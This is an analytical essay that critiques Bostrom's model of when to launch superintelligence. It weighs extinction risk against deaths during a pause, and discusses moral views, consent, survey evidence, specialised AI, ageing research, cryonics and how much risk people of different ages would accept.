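
The middle column is hard to take seriously as advice. It implies that people should accept a 60% chance of immediate death for a long life they would probably never get. When a prize is 35 times what people already have, even a small chance of it dominates the average. The last column is more believable, but it depends on a discount rate that counts a year of life a century from now as only a twentieth of a year today, and people who expect to enjoy that year could fairly object to that rate.

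Both models also assume that the death rate falls on the day of the launch, but most treatments would first have to go through trials and reach patients. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that AI's benefits will probably come late because progress depends on "weak links", the steps not yet automated. Harm may come sooner, since a criminal needs to break only one link. Without discounting, a ten-year gap between launch and treatment would hardly change the break-even risk of 97%, but with a 3% discount rate it would lower the break-even risk from 44% to 31%.

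### Models of ageing in which nobody ages

In both models, a 9-year-old and a 90-year-old have the same chance of dying each year. Economists call this assumption "perpetual youth". *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), which also uses it, describes it as elegant but not fully realistic. The assumption is a strange choice for a paper about ending ageing, and it makes waiting look much more dangerous than it is.

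A death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die in the first year, or about 205 million. By Bostrom's own count, the real figure is about 62 million, or 0.76%. The model overstates the number of deaths during a short delay by a factor of more than three because it spreads the risk of dying evenly over time. For most people who have 40 years left on average, that risk starts low and climbs.

If the rule for when to stop waiting uses 0.76%, and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, not 19%. That would take 11 years instead of eight months from a starting risk of 20%, and 20 years instead of nine from 50%. The best delays are slightly shorter, roughly 10 and 17 years, because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged during the wait. From a starting risk of 5%, people should still launch at once.

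This correction does not change the 97% figure, because the choice between launching now and never launching depends only on the total number of years people have left. But it undermines the finding that the best delays are usually short, at least when safety improves at a steady, moderate pace. Discounting, a better life after launch or a burst of progress after AGI would change the figures again. With such a burst, a pause of a year or two could still be enough.

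Waiting somewhat too long also does less harm than one might expect. In the original model, with a starting risk of 50%, launching after 20 years instead of nine would lower people's expected years of life by about 11%, from 910 to 813, but would cut the chance of extinction at launch by two-thirds, from 18.6% to 6.1%. Anyone who cares even moderately about what happens after their own death would probably accept a shorter expected life for that reduction in risk, but the model leaves such concerns out.

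### Outcomes worse than death

In both models, the worst outcome is that everyone dies, which is given a value of zero. Bostrom observes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher than his figures suggest. But survival under such a system, or under a dictator who controlled it, might be worse than death, and life-extending medicine could keep people imprisoned for centuries.

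Suppose there is a probability w that people live for 1,400 years in misery, and that each of those years is k times as bad as a good year is good. The break-even extinction risk becomes

x < 0.97 − (1 + k) · w

If a miserable year is as bad as a good year is good, a 10% chance of this outcome lowers the break-even risk to 77%. If it is five times as bad, the same chance lowers the break-even risk to 37%. If it is ten times as bad, a 9% chance is enough to make launching a mistake even with no risk of extinction.

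Nobody can measure k, and people may reasonably think w is tiny. But the long lifespans that produce the 97% also magnify the harm from a bad outcome, and leaving that outcome out amounts to setting its probability to zero. Someone who accepts a small chance of 1,400 good years as a reason to launch should also count a small chance of an equally long, terrible life as a reason to wait.

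## Whose lives count, and who has to agree

Bostrom's 2026 calculations include only people alive today, and this assumption, more than any other, makes an early launch look attractive. It comes from the person-affecting view, which holds that effects matter only if they fall on people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, a couple who decide not to have a child harm nobody, because there is no child to miss out.

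On the impersonal view, possible future people also count. Suppose a virus left everyone on Earth infertile but otherwise healthy, and the last generation lived comfortably to 90. On this view, that would be one of the worst things that could happen, because billions of people would never get to live. On the person-affecting view, it would be bad only to the extent that it made life worse for people already here.

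### Ten million years or sixteen months

The best-known argument for putting safety before speed on the impersonal view is also Bostrom's. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins as if arguing for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

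He still concludes that safety matters far more. If the usable future lasts T years, a delay of d years loses only about d/T of it, while extinction loses all of it. So a delay is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by more than d/T. Galaxies last for billions of years, but even if T is only one billion, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to 0.01 × 1 billion, or 10 million years.

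For people now alive, the simple count of deaths gave sixteen months. The table adds two intermediate cases. One assumes about 12 billion people will be born in the next century. The other uses Bostrom's conservative estimate, cited in Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), that 10^16 people might yet live on Earth.

| Who counts | Delay justified by a one-point cut in extinction risk |
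|---|---|
| People alive now | about 16 months |
| People alive now or born in the next century | about 3 years |
| Everyone who might yet live on Earth | about 1.6 million years |
| Everyone who might live among the stars | over 10 million years |

Counting our grandchildren's generation roughly doubles the delay that is worth accepting. The enormous figures come from counting people in the very distant future, and many critics object that this makes the 8 billion people now alive almost irrelevant. They also doubt that anyone can predict how a policy will affect the world in a million years. That is a good objection to most claims about the far future, but extinction is an exception because we know there would be no people afterwards.

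The argument may also apply less well to AI than to an asteroid. An AI that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxies itself, so the future would not be empty. Whether that future would be worth anything depends on whether the AI could have experiences and on what it cared about. Nobody knows, but even a small chance that an AI civilisation would be worthless is enough to restore most of the argument. If that chance were 10%, a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would still justify a delay of a million years.

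Häggström calls the 2026 paper's focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, but Bostrom had already sketched it in the last paragraphs of his 2003 paper. If nobody now alive could live to enjoy that vast future, he wrote, each living person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. But he thought it overconfident to put the chance of living that long below about 1%. Because the potential gain is so large, he argued, someone with the person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, and should care a good deal about speed. The 2026 paper quantifies that trade-off.

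The person-affecting view doesn't always favour speed, however. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book, points out that people who hold it should fear extinction again as soon as society has a modest chance of greatly extending life without advanced AI. They would then have centuries of life to lose and less need to take risks with AI to live longer.

### The dispute on LessWrong

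Bostrom posted the 2026 paper on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk. He warned in a note at the top that he had set aside the impersonal analysis for future work that "might never get done", but many of the replies were still hostile.

The main complaint was that the moral assumption determines the answer in advance. If only the welfare of living people counts, as the person-affecting view holds, and only AI can save them from death, then they should accept almost any risk to build it. One critic compared this view to not wanting to die and not minding killing other people to avoid it. The comparison is unfair, because the view gives equal weight to everyone alive. Some people hold it out of altruism, since they think morality is about helping people who exist rather than creating more of them.

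Critics made a stronger objection when they said that living people care about more than their own healthy years. Most want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Even on a person-affecting view, destroying the things people care about most is arguably bad for them. Bostrom considers love for relatives but expects its effects to roughly cancel out, because grandparents might want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people might want to hurry for their parents' sake. But this covers only relatives who are already alive, and Häggström objects that the analysis leaves out his own concern for future generations.

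How much this omission matters depends on how strong the concern is. Suppose the survival of humanity is worth as much to someone as k extra years of their own life. In the choice between launching now and never launching, the break-even risk becomes

x < 1 − (40 + k) / (1,400 + k)

If k is 40, so that humanity's survival matters as much to people as the rest of their own natural life, the break-even risk falls only from 97% to 94%. It would take a k of 1,400 to bring the risk down to about 50%. With k at 40 and a 3% discount rate, though, the break-even risk falls from 44% to 28%. The critics are right that the calculation leaves out concern for humanity's survival, but including a moderate amount doesn't reverse the result.

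The two sides also disagreed about how much weight governments give future people. Critics pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to counting all possible future people equally, since they spend much more on present comforts than on climate change or nuclear waste and leave large debts to the next generation. Another defender of the paper cited falling birth rates as evidence that few people give much weight to future generations.

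Both sides are right here, because people can care less about future people and still care whether there are any. Even a little concern for each future person also adds up when there could be so many. A government that gave each of the 10^16 possible future people a thousandth of the weight of a living citizen would still accept about 1,600 years of delay to cut extinction risk by one percentage point.

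Bostrom also defended the paper more generally, saying that philosophers often work out what a moral view implies without endorsing it, and that he had done the same for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but he would give it some seats in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which each plausible moral view has a say. This is a good defence of writing the paper but a weaker one of its wording, because in the conclusion he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count.

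Another commenter pointed out a consequence of Bostrom's footnote that P(doom) can also mean the expected share of the population that dies. The simplest model therefore treats two outcomes as equally bad: a 97% chance that everyone dies, and the certain death of 97% of people while the rest live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would call the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should prefer it, because it would leave about 250 million survivors who could rebuild.

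Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not. He added that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These distinctions are reasonable, but they also mean that showing a launch would raise average lifespan isn't enough to justify it.

### Whether a thousand years would be worth having

The case for gambling on AI also assumes that people would benefit from living much longer. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living far beyond that adds little, because a life can hold only so much. If years after 70 count for nothing, a 30-year-old who can expect to live 36 of the 40 years before then would gain at most four years that matter from a successful launch. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 36/40, or 10%. If AI also made every year twice as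 good, the break-even risk would be 55%.

Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses age with problems that now come with it, such as pain, illness and loneliness. He argues that someone restored to full health, among friends who were also young again, would have as much to look forward to as a child. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much the patients wanted to live. The study is good evidence that life doesn't stop being valuable at 70, but it can't show how valuable another year would be to someone who had already lived for centuries.

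The "fair innings" view, an older idea in medical ethics, holds that everyone is entitled to a normal lifespan, so people who would otherwise die young should come first when treatment is scarce. It is easily confused with the full cup, but it doesn't deny that an extra year is valuable to an old person. Applied to AI, it would give more weight to deaths from extinction, which would include more than two billion children, than to deaths from delay, which mostly happen to old people. But as Bostrom notes, the lifespan people are entitled to would presumably grow if living to 500 became normal. People who died at 85 just before the cure might then also seem to have been denied their fair share.

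Bostrom is more sympathetic to giving priority to the worst off, which means giving more weight to benefits for people whose lives are going badly. He argues that this favours an earlier launch, since people who are sick, poor or close to death have less to lose and more to gain. His argument is less convincing because treatments for ageing would probably reach the poor no sooner than statins did, whereas extinction would kill everyone at once.

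Deciding who is worst off is also hard, because an old person has less life ahead than a child but has already had much more. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks their claims to it are about equal, which suggests that total lifespan matters rather than how much of it someone has already had. On that measure, people of about 80 in rich countries may be the worst off, since younger people can expect to gain more from future medicine.

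In his 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams made the classic argument that immortality would be bad for us. The title comes from a Czech play whose heroine, Elina Makropulos, has taken an elixir that has kept her at 42 for three hundred years. She is bored, cold and indifferent to everything, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams thought death was bad for people while they still had what he called "categorical desires", which give them a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. But he thought these desires would eventually run out. A person whose character stayed the same would at some point have done everything that could matter to someone of that character. If their character kept changing, they might escape boredom, but only by becoming someone whose life the original person had no particular reason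 to want.

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that many pleasures don't wear out. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that they can may never want to do it again, but people return to music, good food and friends all their lives, as long as they don't have too much at once. He also thought a person could change a great deal over centuries and still care about their future, as people already do over ordinary lifetimes.

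Williams's point about boredom makes little difference to the argument about AI, because people who had stopped ageing could still choose to die. If everyone tired of life at 342, the age of Elina Makropulos, the average person would still have about 280 years left instead of 40, and the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to about 86%. His point about changing character matters more. If I have less reason to care about a person who will barely resemble me, distant years of my life should count for less now. This is a better reason than impatience to discount those years, and even a 3% discount rate lowers the break-even risk far more than boredom would.

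### Asking for permission

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to surgery. Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", although a surgeon needs the patient's agreement before a risky operation. Häggström thinks that anyone who wants to build superintelligence should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

In his 2025 paper, Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he can jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström contrasts this driver, who at least asks, with Sam Altman, who had asked few or none of the other 8 billion people on Earth whether OpenAI might put their lives at risk. The benefits of AI could be far greater than five minutes saved, but they don't give its developers the right to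 decide for everyone else.

Medical consent is hard to apply to a whole planet. If everyone had to agree, any one person could veto the project, and few large projects would ever go ahead. But people who can be overruled have not consented in the medical sense, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for collective democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well. He says neither condition is currently met.

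People would also have to agree on how much risk to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would tolerate in return for AI's benefits, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because at 2% per release, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

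Majority rule has problems too. A vote of 60% to 40% would still expose more than three billion people to a risk they had rejected. Children couldn't vote, though they have the most years to lose, and many adults live in countries without free elections. Governments would probably have to decide for their citizens. That would fall well short of what Häggström asks for, but it would come closer than leaving the decision to a few companies.

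### What people say they want

Survey results are mixed on whether people want much longer lives, partly because the answers depend on the question. For its 2013 report *Living to 120 and Beyond*, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about treatments that would slow ageing and let people live to at least 120. Some 56% said they wouldn't want them, although 68% thought most other people would. Just over half (51%) thought the treatments would be bad for society, and 41% thought they would be good.

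Another survey asked about 900 American adults whether they would take a pill that let them live forever at their current age. According to Futurism, 33% said yes, 42% said no and the rest were unsure. The sample was unusual because the youngest group consisted of psychology students and many of the others were over 60. An 85-year-old might also be less keen than a student to stay at their current age forever.

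The idea is more popular when people are asked about ageing rather than living forever. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports a National Geographic survey of 1,000 American adults. Of these, 61% would stop their biological age at a particular year if they could, and 64% would accept a shorter life if it were free of physical and mental decline. Advocates of life extension could reasonably reply that the alternative was a longer life with frailty, which they are not promising. But only 9% saw ageing as a medical condition that science should actively try to treat. Asked about experimental treatments with risks such as cancer, 48% wanted trials to proceed only with extreme caution, and 13% wanted them to proceed rapidly.

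Many Americans expect both great benefits and great harm from AI. In an October 2025 poll reported by Android Central, 60% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would help solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults at about the same time and reported that two-thirds thought advanced AI developed without proper safeguards would probably cause "significant harm to humanity". That result is hard to interpret, because someone could agree and still expect the safeguards to work.

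Fear of extinction doesn't seem to affect how most people vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Either many people don't fully believe what they tell pollsters, or they don't think their vote can change anything. Either way, their lack of interest is poor evidence that they consent to the risk.

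These questions cover a benefit or a danger, but not whether people would accept the danger to get the benefit. A useful survey would offer a specific bargain, such as a 5% chance that everyone dies within ten years in return for a 50% chance of living to 200 in good health, and vary the numbers. Häggström expects that most people would find the question absurd and refuse even a 1% risk for the chance to live to 1,000. He may be right, but he is guessing. These surveys also covered only Americans, who are about 4% of the people whose consent he wants.

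### Whether delay needs consent too

People who would die during a pause haven't agreed to wait either. Requiring everyone's consent can't settle the matter in favour of either side, because if each person could veto both launching superintelligence and waiting, neither would be allowed.

Launching is morally different from waiting, though, because people have a strong claim not to be killed by somebody else's project and a weaker claim to a cure that nobody has invented yet. A terminally ill person can agree to try a dangerous drug because the danger is mostly to themselves, but they can't agree to a launch on behalf of a healthy child on the other side of the world.

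Delay still carries moral responsibility. A government that banned developing superintelligence would be using force to stop people from seeking a cure, and would owe them a justification. Democracies already make similar decisions when they keep unproven drugs off the market, even though some patients die waiting. They don't ask each patient to agree, but voters can change the law if they think it is too strict.

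There is also good reason to demand more agreement for a launch than for a short pause, because voters could reverse a decision to wait but nobody could reverse a launch that killed everyone. The argument weakens as the pause gets longer, because people who die during it never get another vote. Bostrom worries that the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and might keep delaying the launch at the expense of the old and the sick. A pause that ended automatically unless voters renewed it would at least force each new majority to take responsibility for the delay.

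## Whether the cures require superintelligence soon

A delay costs fewer lives if something other than superintelligence can save the people who are waiting. Bostrom's simplest calculation leaves this possibility out, because people who never launch superintelligence get their 40 remaining years and no more. Suppose there is a probability c that other medicine ends ageing in time for the average person. The break-even risk is then

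x < (1 − 40/1,400) · (1 − c)

A 10% chance lowers it from 97% to 87%, and a 50% chance to 49%. Anyone who wants to gamble on superintelligence therefore has to show that the alternatives are poor.

### Specialised AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that AI becomes uncontrollable when it is highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. He would ban that combination and allow "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties. AlphaGo, for example, was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, whose president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, has made the same case. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports that Tegmark called for tool AI instead of AGI in a talk in Lisbon. Web Summit's *The 95% AI* reports that he later renamed it "the 95% AI" and gave AlphaFold and self-driving cars as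 examples. He thinks discovering drugs doesn't require superintelligence, which he would prohibit until scientists can show that it is safe and the public accepts it.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would be general and very capable but have no goals of its own. It would form theories about the world and answer questions with stated probabilities, and people would decide what to do with the answers.

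In medicine, all three proposals leave human researchers in charge, so they give up Amodei's "virtual biologist". How much longer cures would take depends on which stages of the work take the most time. The Vienna team's example was a 36-month research project that very powerful AI could cut to 3.6 months. If specialised tools made the thinking five times faster and the laboratory work twice as fast, the project would take a little over 12 months. Trials would then take seven years, so patients would get the drug after 8.0 years instead of 7.3. The loss would be much greater if superintelligence could also shorten the trials, or if ending ageing needed ideas that people with good tools would never have.

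In a chapter called *Engineering the future*, Aguirre accepts that waiting until AGI is safe means a real loss, because "it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases". He adds that almost everyone will still benefit. That holds if the wait is short. Over ten years, at most about 8% of people now alive would die, but at 2024 American death rates, almost 60% of 80-year-olds would.

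One objection is that the tools may be too weak. In *F Cancer*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus argues that beating cancer will take deeper forms of AI that reason better about chemistry, physics and biology. This counts against relying on today's models, but a system that reasons well about biology need not be general or autonomous. A harder problem is deciding how much reasoning ability, generality and autonomy to combine in one system. Robin, the system that proposed a treatment for macular degeneration, already had a little of all three. It was useful largely for that reason, so companies will keep wanting to add more.

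The other objection is that a specialised tool can still be very dangerous. In the comments under *The costs of caution*, one reader argued that society could slow the development of large language models and carry on with medical AI. Another replied that an AI as good at viral genomes as GPT-4 was at language would already threaten civilisation. The technology has since moved some way in that direction. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used a model trained on DNA to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. They had deliberately excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data.

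If the tools created a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, they would cause about 8 million deaths a year on average, and would have to prevent about 13% of all other deaths to make up for it. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre argues for legal liability and for restricting who can get powerful systems, much as governments restrict information about nuclear weapons. Restricting access seems sensible, but it is difficult to enforce once anyone can download a model. The objection also applies to general AI, which could help with biological weapons too. It favours superintelligence only if superintelligence arrives safely and then protects people from everyone else's tools.

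### Getting more from today's AI

A less ambitious plan is to use existing AI better and fix the parts of medicine that AI doesn't touch. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) considers more accurate reading of medical images AI's biggest contribution to medicine so far, and randomised trials support this. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, screening with AI detected 29% more breast cancers and cut the work of reading scans by 44%.

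Some officials expect much more. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that two new government supercomputers could help turn most cancers into "manageable conditions" within five to eight years (Fortune, 2025). Trey Ideker, who leads a government-funded cancer programme, told the magazine that AI and big data could make "a massive dent" in cancer in that time, but that AI alone would not solve it. He thought researchers mainly lacked well-organised data, not computing power.

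Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, has developed this into an argument against waiting for superintelligence. In the institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, she contends that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does. She would use AI to run better trials and cut medical paperwork.

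The length of drug trials supports her argument. If a drug takes three years to design and seven to test, cutting the testing to four years saves three years, as much as an AI that designs the drug instantly. Governments could achieve some of that saving now with quicker approvals, shared health records and standing networks of hospitals ready to enrol patients.

Money is another limit. In Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Javorsky asks whether a race to superintelligence is the best use of capital for saving lives. The TAME trial of metformin needed less than $100 million and stalled for years without it, while Anthropic's share sale raised about 800 times that amount. But investors buy shares in AI companies because they expect a profit, so if AI slowed down, most of that money would go to other profitable investments and not to trials of a cheap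 generic drug, which only governments and charities could be expected to pay for.

Existing drugs could also save many people without any new science. In 2023 the World Health Organization estimated that if every country treated high blood pressure as well as the best-performing ones do, this would prevent 76 million deaths by 2050. About 62 million people die each year, so this could make up for about a year's delay.

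This plan can't end natural death. Preventing half of all deaths at every age would add only about eight years to life expectancy, because the survivors would keep ageing. Someone who would be satisfied with eight more good years has little reason to gamble on superintelligence, but living for centuries would require a treatment for ageing itself.

### Ordinary research on ageing

Scientists were studying ageing long before anyone expected AI to help, and they could continue during a pause. Nobody has stopped ageing even in a mouse, but a treatment could weaken the argument against a pause without stopping ageing. If it gave everybody the death rate of a person eight years younger, it would roughly halve deaths from ageing, which are the main harm from each year's delay.

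Bostrom doubts that such a treatment will come soon enough to matter. Even if AI just short of AGI made medical breakthroughs, the resulting treatments would have to go through trials and then reach billions of people. He thinks that if death rates change suddenly around the time AGI arrives, they are more likely to rise than fall, because of new bioweapons, drone swarms or war. He considers a breakthrough without AGI more plausible if AGI is still decades away.

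This is a good reason not to count on ordinary research in the next five years, but a weaker one over twenty or thirty. Age also matters, because a 30-year-old can wait for a slow research programme and an 85-year-old can't.

Tangible progress towards escape velocity might also make supporters of life extension more willing to slow AI down. Alex P, who has spent time among them, expects this in *Alex P's Shortform*, and writes that they are very excited about AI curing ageing and dismiss concerns about its safety. This is one person's impression, but it fits the logic of the timing models.

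### How a lower death rate changes the best launch date

In those models, people stop waiting when another year of safety work gains them less than they lose by waiting. Part of that loss is the chance of dying during the year, so a lower death rate reduces it. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI exists but before anyone launches it. In this case, ageing has ended before the launch, and a successful launch can't make people live any longer.

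The best pause gets longer, "but not dramatically so". One reason is that people who discount the future at 3% a year are impatient even if they never die. Before the breakthrough, a 2.5% death rate and a 3% discount rate together make the future lose value at 5.5% a year. Afterwards it still loses about 3.1% a year, so abolishing almost all deaths removes less than half of the reason to hurry. With a discount rate of 1.5%, the total falls from 4.0% to 1.6%, which is proportionally a much larger drop. The other reason is that Bostrom expects most safety progress to come soon after AGI arrives, which leaves less to gain from a long pause.

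The table shows both effects, assuming a starting risk of 50% and a life after launch twice as good as life now. It leaves out Bostrom's adjustment for caution. With "steady" progress, safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. With "slowing" progress, the rate starts at 90% a year when AGI arrives and falls to 10% after fifteen months, as in the earlier example.

| Discount rate | Steady progress, death rate 1/40 | Steady progress, ageing already ended | Slowing progress, death rate 1/40 | Slowing progress, ageing already ended |
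|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.7 years | 14 years | 15 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.5% | 7.7 years | 19 years | 15 months | 8.6 years |
| None | 9.2 years | 47 years | 15 months | 37 years |

If people don't discount the future, ending ageing before launching superintelligence makes it worth waiting decades to launch, until the risk falls to about a third of one percent. They still launch eventually because life afterwards is better. If it were no better, people who had already stopped ageing would have no reason to accept any risk.

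Bostrom also points out that people could decide to wait before the breakthrough happened if they were confident it was coming, because they could already expect to live longer. In his example, they learn that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, and decide to launch in 50 years' time. They would face five years at the present risk of death and 45 at a tenth of it, which adds up to the same risk as 9.5 years at the present level.

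This arithmetic works if the *death rate* falls by 90%. A treatment that made people decline 90% more slowly would do much less, because it would keep each person's risk about where it was when treatment began. That would be excellent for a 40-year-old. But someone who is 70 now would start treatment at 75, with a risk of nearly 3% a year. A rough calculation from American death rates gives them about a four in five chance of dying before the launch, compared with about one in four during an ordinary ten-year wait. So Bostrom's bargain requires rejuvenation, at least for the old.

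A LessWrong commenter, DaystarEld, complained that Bostrom treats this possibility as a side case. The paper models eight scenarios for safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence over the next 20 to 40 years. DaystarEld concluded that the paper is really written from the standpoint of someone over 60 with cancer and no family. Another commenter objected that Bostrom does model falling death rates and finds that they justify longer waits. DaystarEld replied that this modelling shows what would happen if death rates fell, but not how likely they are to fall.

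The complaint is fair, because the chance of a breakthrough without AGI is effectively zero in Bostrom's main results, and by the formula at the start of this section the break-even risk falls in proportion to that chance. But nobody has a good estimate of it, and DaystarEld didn't offer one. Bostrom replied without numbers. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify slower AI, but said that this progress had been slow so far, and suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this last point as another reason to pause as late as possible, when the AI available to researchers would be most useful.

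### Cryonics

Cryonics means preserving the dead at low temperature in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Some people prefer the term brain preservation, because chemicals can partly replace the cold. The idea assumes that long-term memory and personality lie mostly in the pattern of connections between brain cells. Those connections don't vanish the moment the heart stops, so preserving them might keep the person recoverable. *Brain preservation to prevent involuntary death* argues that today's methods may already be good enough.

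The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that society would feel less pressure to rush towards superintelligence for cures if brain preservation gave dying people a plausible route to future medicine. He cites surveys in which neuroscientists gave a median probability of 40% that memories could survive in a well-preserved brain, and doctors gave a median of 25% for eventual revival, according to the Cryonics Society. He has a stake in the idea, since he writes *Preserving Hope*, the newsletter of the Brain Preservation Foundation.

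These figures are opinions about something nobody has done. They also assume good preservation, which many people wouldn't get. Someone who dies alone at night may not be found for hours, and advanced dementia destroys many of the brain's connections before death.

Even if the doctors are right, preservation would change the best launch date less than one might expect. Suppose everyone who died during a pause were preserved, and each had a 25% chance of revival after a successful launch. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay would rise from about nine years to about twelve. Because their revival would depend on a successful launch, the preserved people would share the risk with everyone else.

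Cryonics matters more to the choice between launching now and never launching, if somebody can eventually revive people without superintelligence. A 25% chance of another 1,400 years is worth 350 years on average, which lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 72%. By the same reasoning, even a 3% chance is worth 42 years, more than the average person has left. Anyone who finds the 97% persuasive should therefore probably sign up for cryonics, which threatens nobody else. Someone who thinks the 3% calculation is absurd has reason to distrust the 97% too, since both let a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweigh everything else.

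Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics would justify slower AI, but he sees formidable social obstacles. He thinks there is a decent chance that adequate technology has existed for decades, yet hardly anyone uses it. He suggests this is partly because cryonics cuts people off from the lives they knew. Cryonics organisations have preserved only several hundred people since 1967, while about 62 million die every year. If one dying person in a hundred chose preservation and a quarter of them were revived, that would save about 155,000 people for each year of delay, or 0.25% of those who died.

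More people might choose brain preservation if the evidence for it improved. Zeleznikow-Johnston says that researchers trying to decode a memory from a preserved brain expect to succeed within five years. Success would show that the information survives. Rebuilding a living person from it would be far harder and might take a superintelligence.

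## Who gains from speed, and how that affects a race

Anyone who doubts that other medical advances will come in time to save them has a personal reason to want superintelligence soon, whoever builds it. If a laboratory in Shanghai found a cure for ageing, a patient in Ohio could take it and would live just as long as if the discovery had come from California. Commercial and military rivalry, by contrast, are reasons to want to be first, because one side can gain market share or military superiority only at the other's expense.

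Many people presumably want both, but the two motives lead to different reactions to the same proposal.

| Proposal | Someone who wants AI soon | Someone who wants to be first |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer slows down alone | Loses little if rivals are close behind | Loses the lead |
| All developers pause together | Loses the whole length of the pause | Loses little if nobody cheats |
| Rivals share their research | Gains, because everyone gets faster | Loses an advantage |

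A treaty to pause AI development, with good inspections, could satisfy someone who fears only being overtaken, but it would not satisfy someone who fears dying during the pause. That person might even welcome a race they had no wish to win, because competition makes everybody hurry.

The distinction fails if the winner restricts access to the cure. A company could charge more than most people can pay, or a government could refuse to supply an enemy. The winner probably couldn't control the cure forever, since rival scientists would at least know that one was possible. But a patent lasts about 20 years, and few 80-year-olds can wait that long, so a temporary monopoly would be almost as bad for them as a permanent one.

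Some people might also want to live longer than their rivals. In *Billionaires vs. time* (Ngo, 2025), the bioethicist Christopher Wareham points out that "the longer you're around, the more your wealth compounds", and that wealth brings political influence. A dictator who hoped to outlive opponents would have a reason to keep the treatment from them.

### How age changes the risk worth taking

In Bostrom's timing model, launching superintelligence at once gives a person the most expected years of life if the extinction risk is no higher than

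p0 = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

As before, m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is 0.105 if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. At that rate, someone who can expect to live 9 more years should accept a risk of up to about 51%, and someone who can expect 55 more years only about 14%. If the risk today were 50%, the older person would want to launch now and the younger one would want to wait 12 years.

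These figures are only illustrative, because the model keeps each person's death rate constant. The last column of the table instead uses the actual American death rate at each age in 2024.

| Age | Average years left | Highest acceptable risk, constant death rate | Highest acceptable risk, actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59.7 | 13% | about 0% |
| 40 | 41.0 | 18% | 1.4% |
| 60 | 23.6 | 28% | 7% |
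| 80 | 9.4 | 50% | 30% |
| 90 | 4.6 | 67% | 56% |

With actual death rates, the generations disagree far more. A 20-year-old's death rate is already about as low as a successful launch would make it, so she loses almost nothing by waiting for a safer one. All these figures assume that AI could reverse ageing. If it could only halt ageing, a 90-year-old would have much less reason to risk a launch.

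### Illness, poverty and grandchildren

Serious illness has the same effect as old age. Under the constant-rate formula, a patient of any age with a life expectancy of two years should accept a risk of up to 82%.

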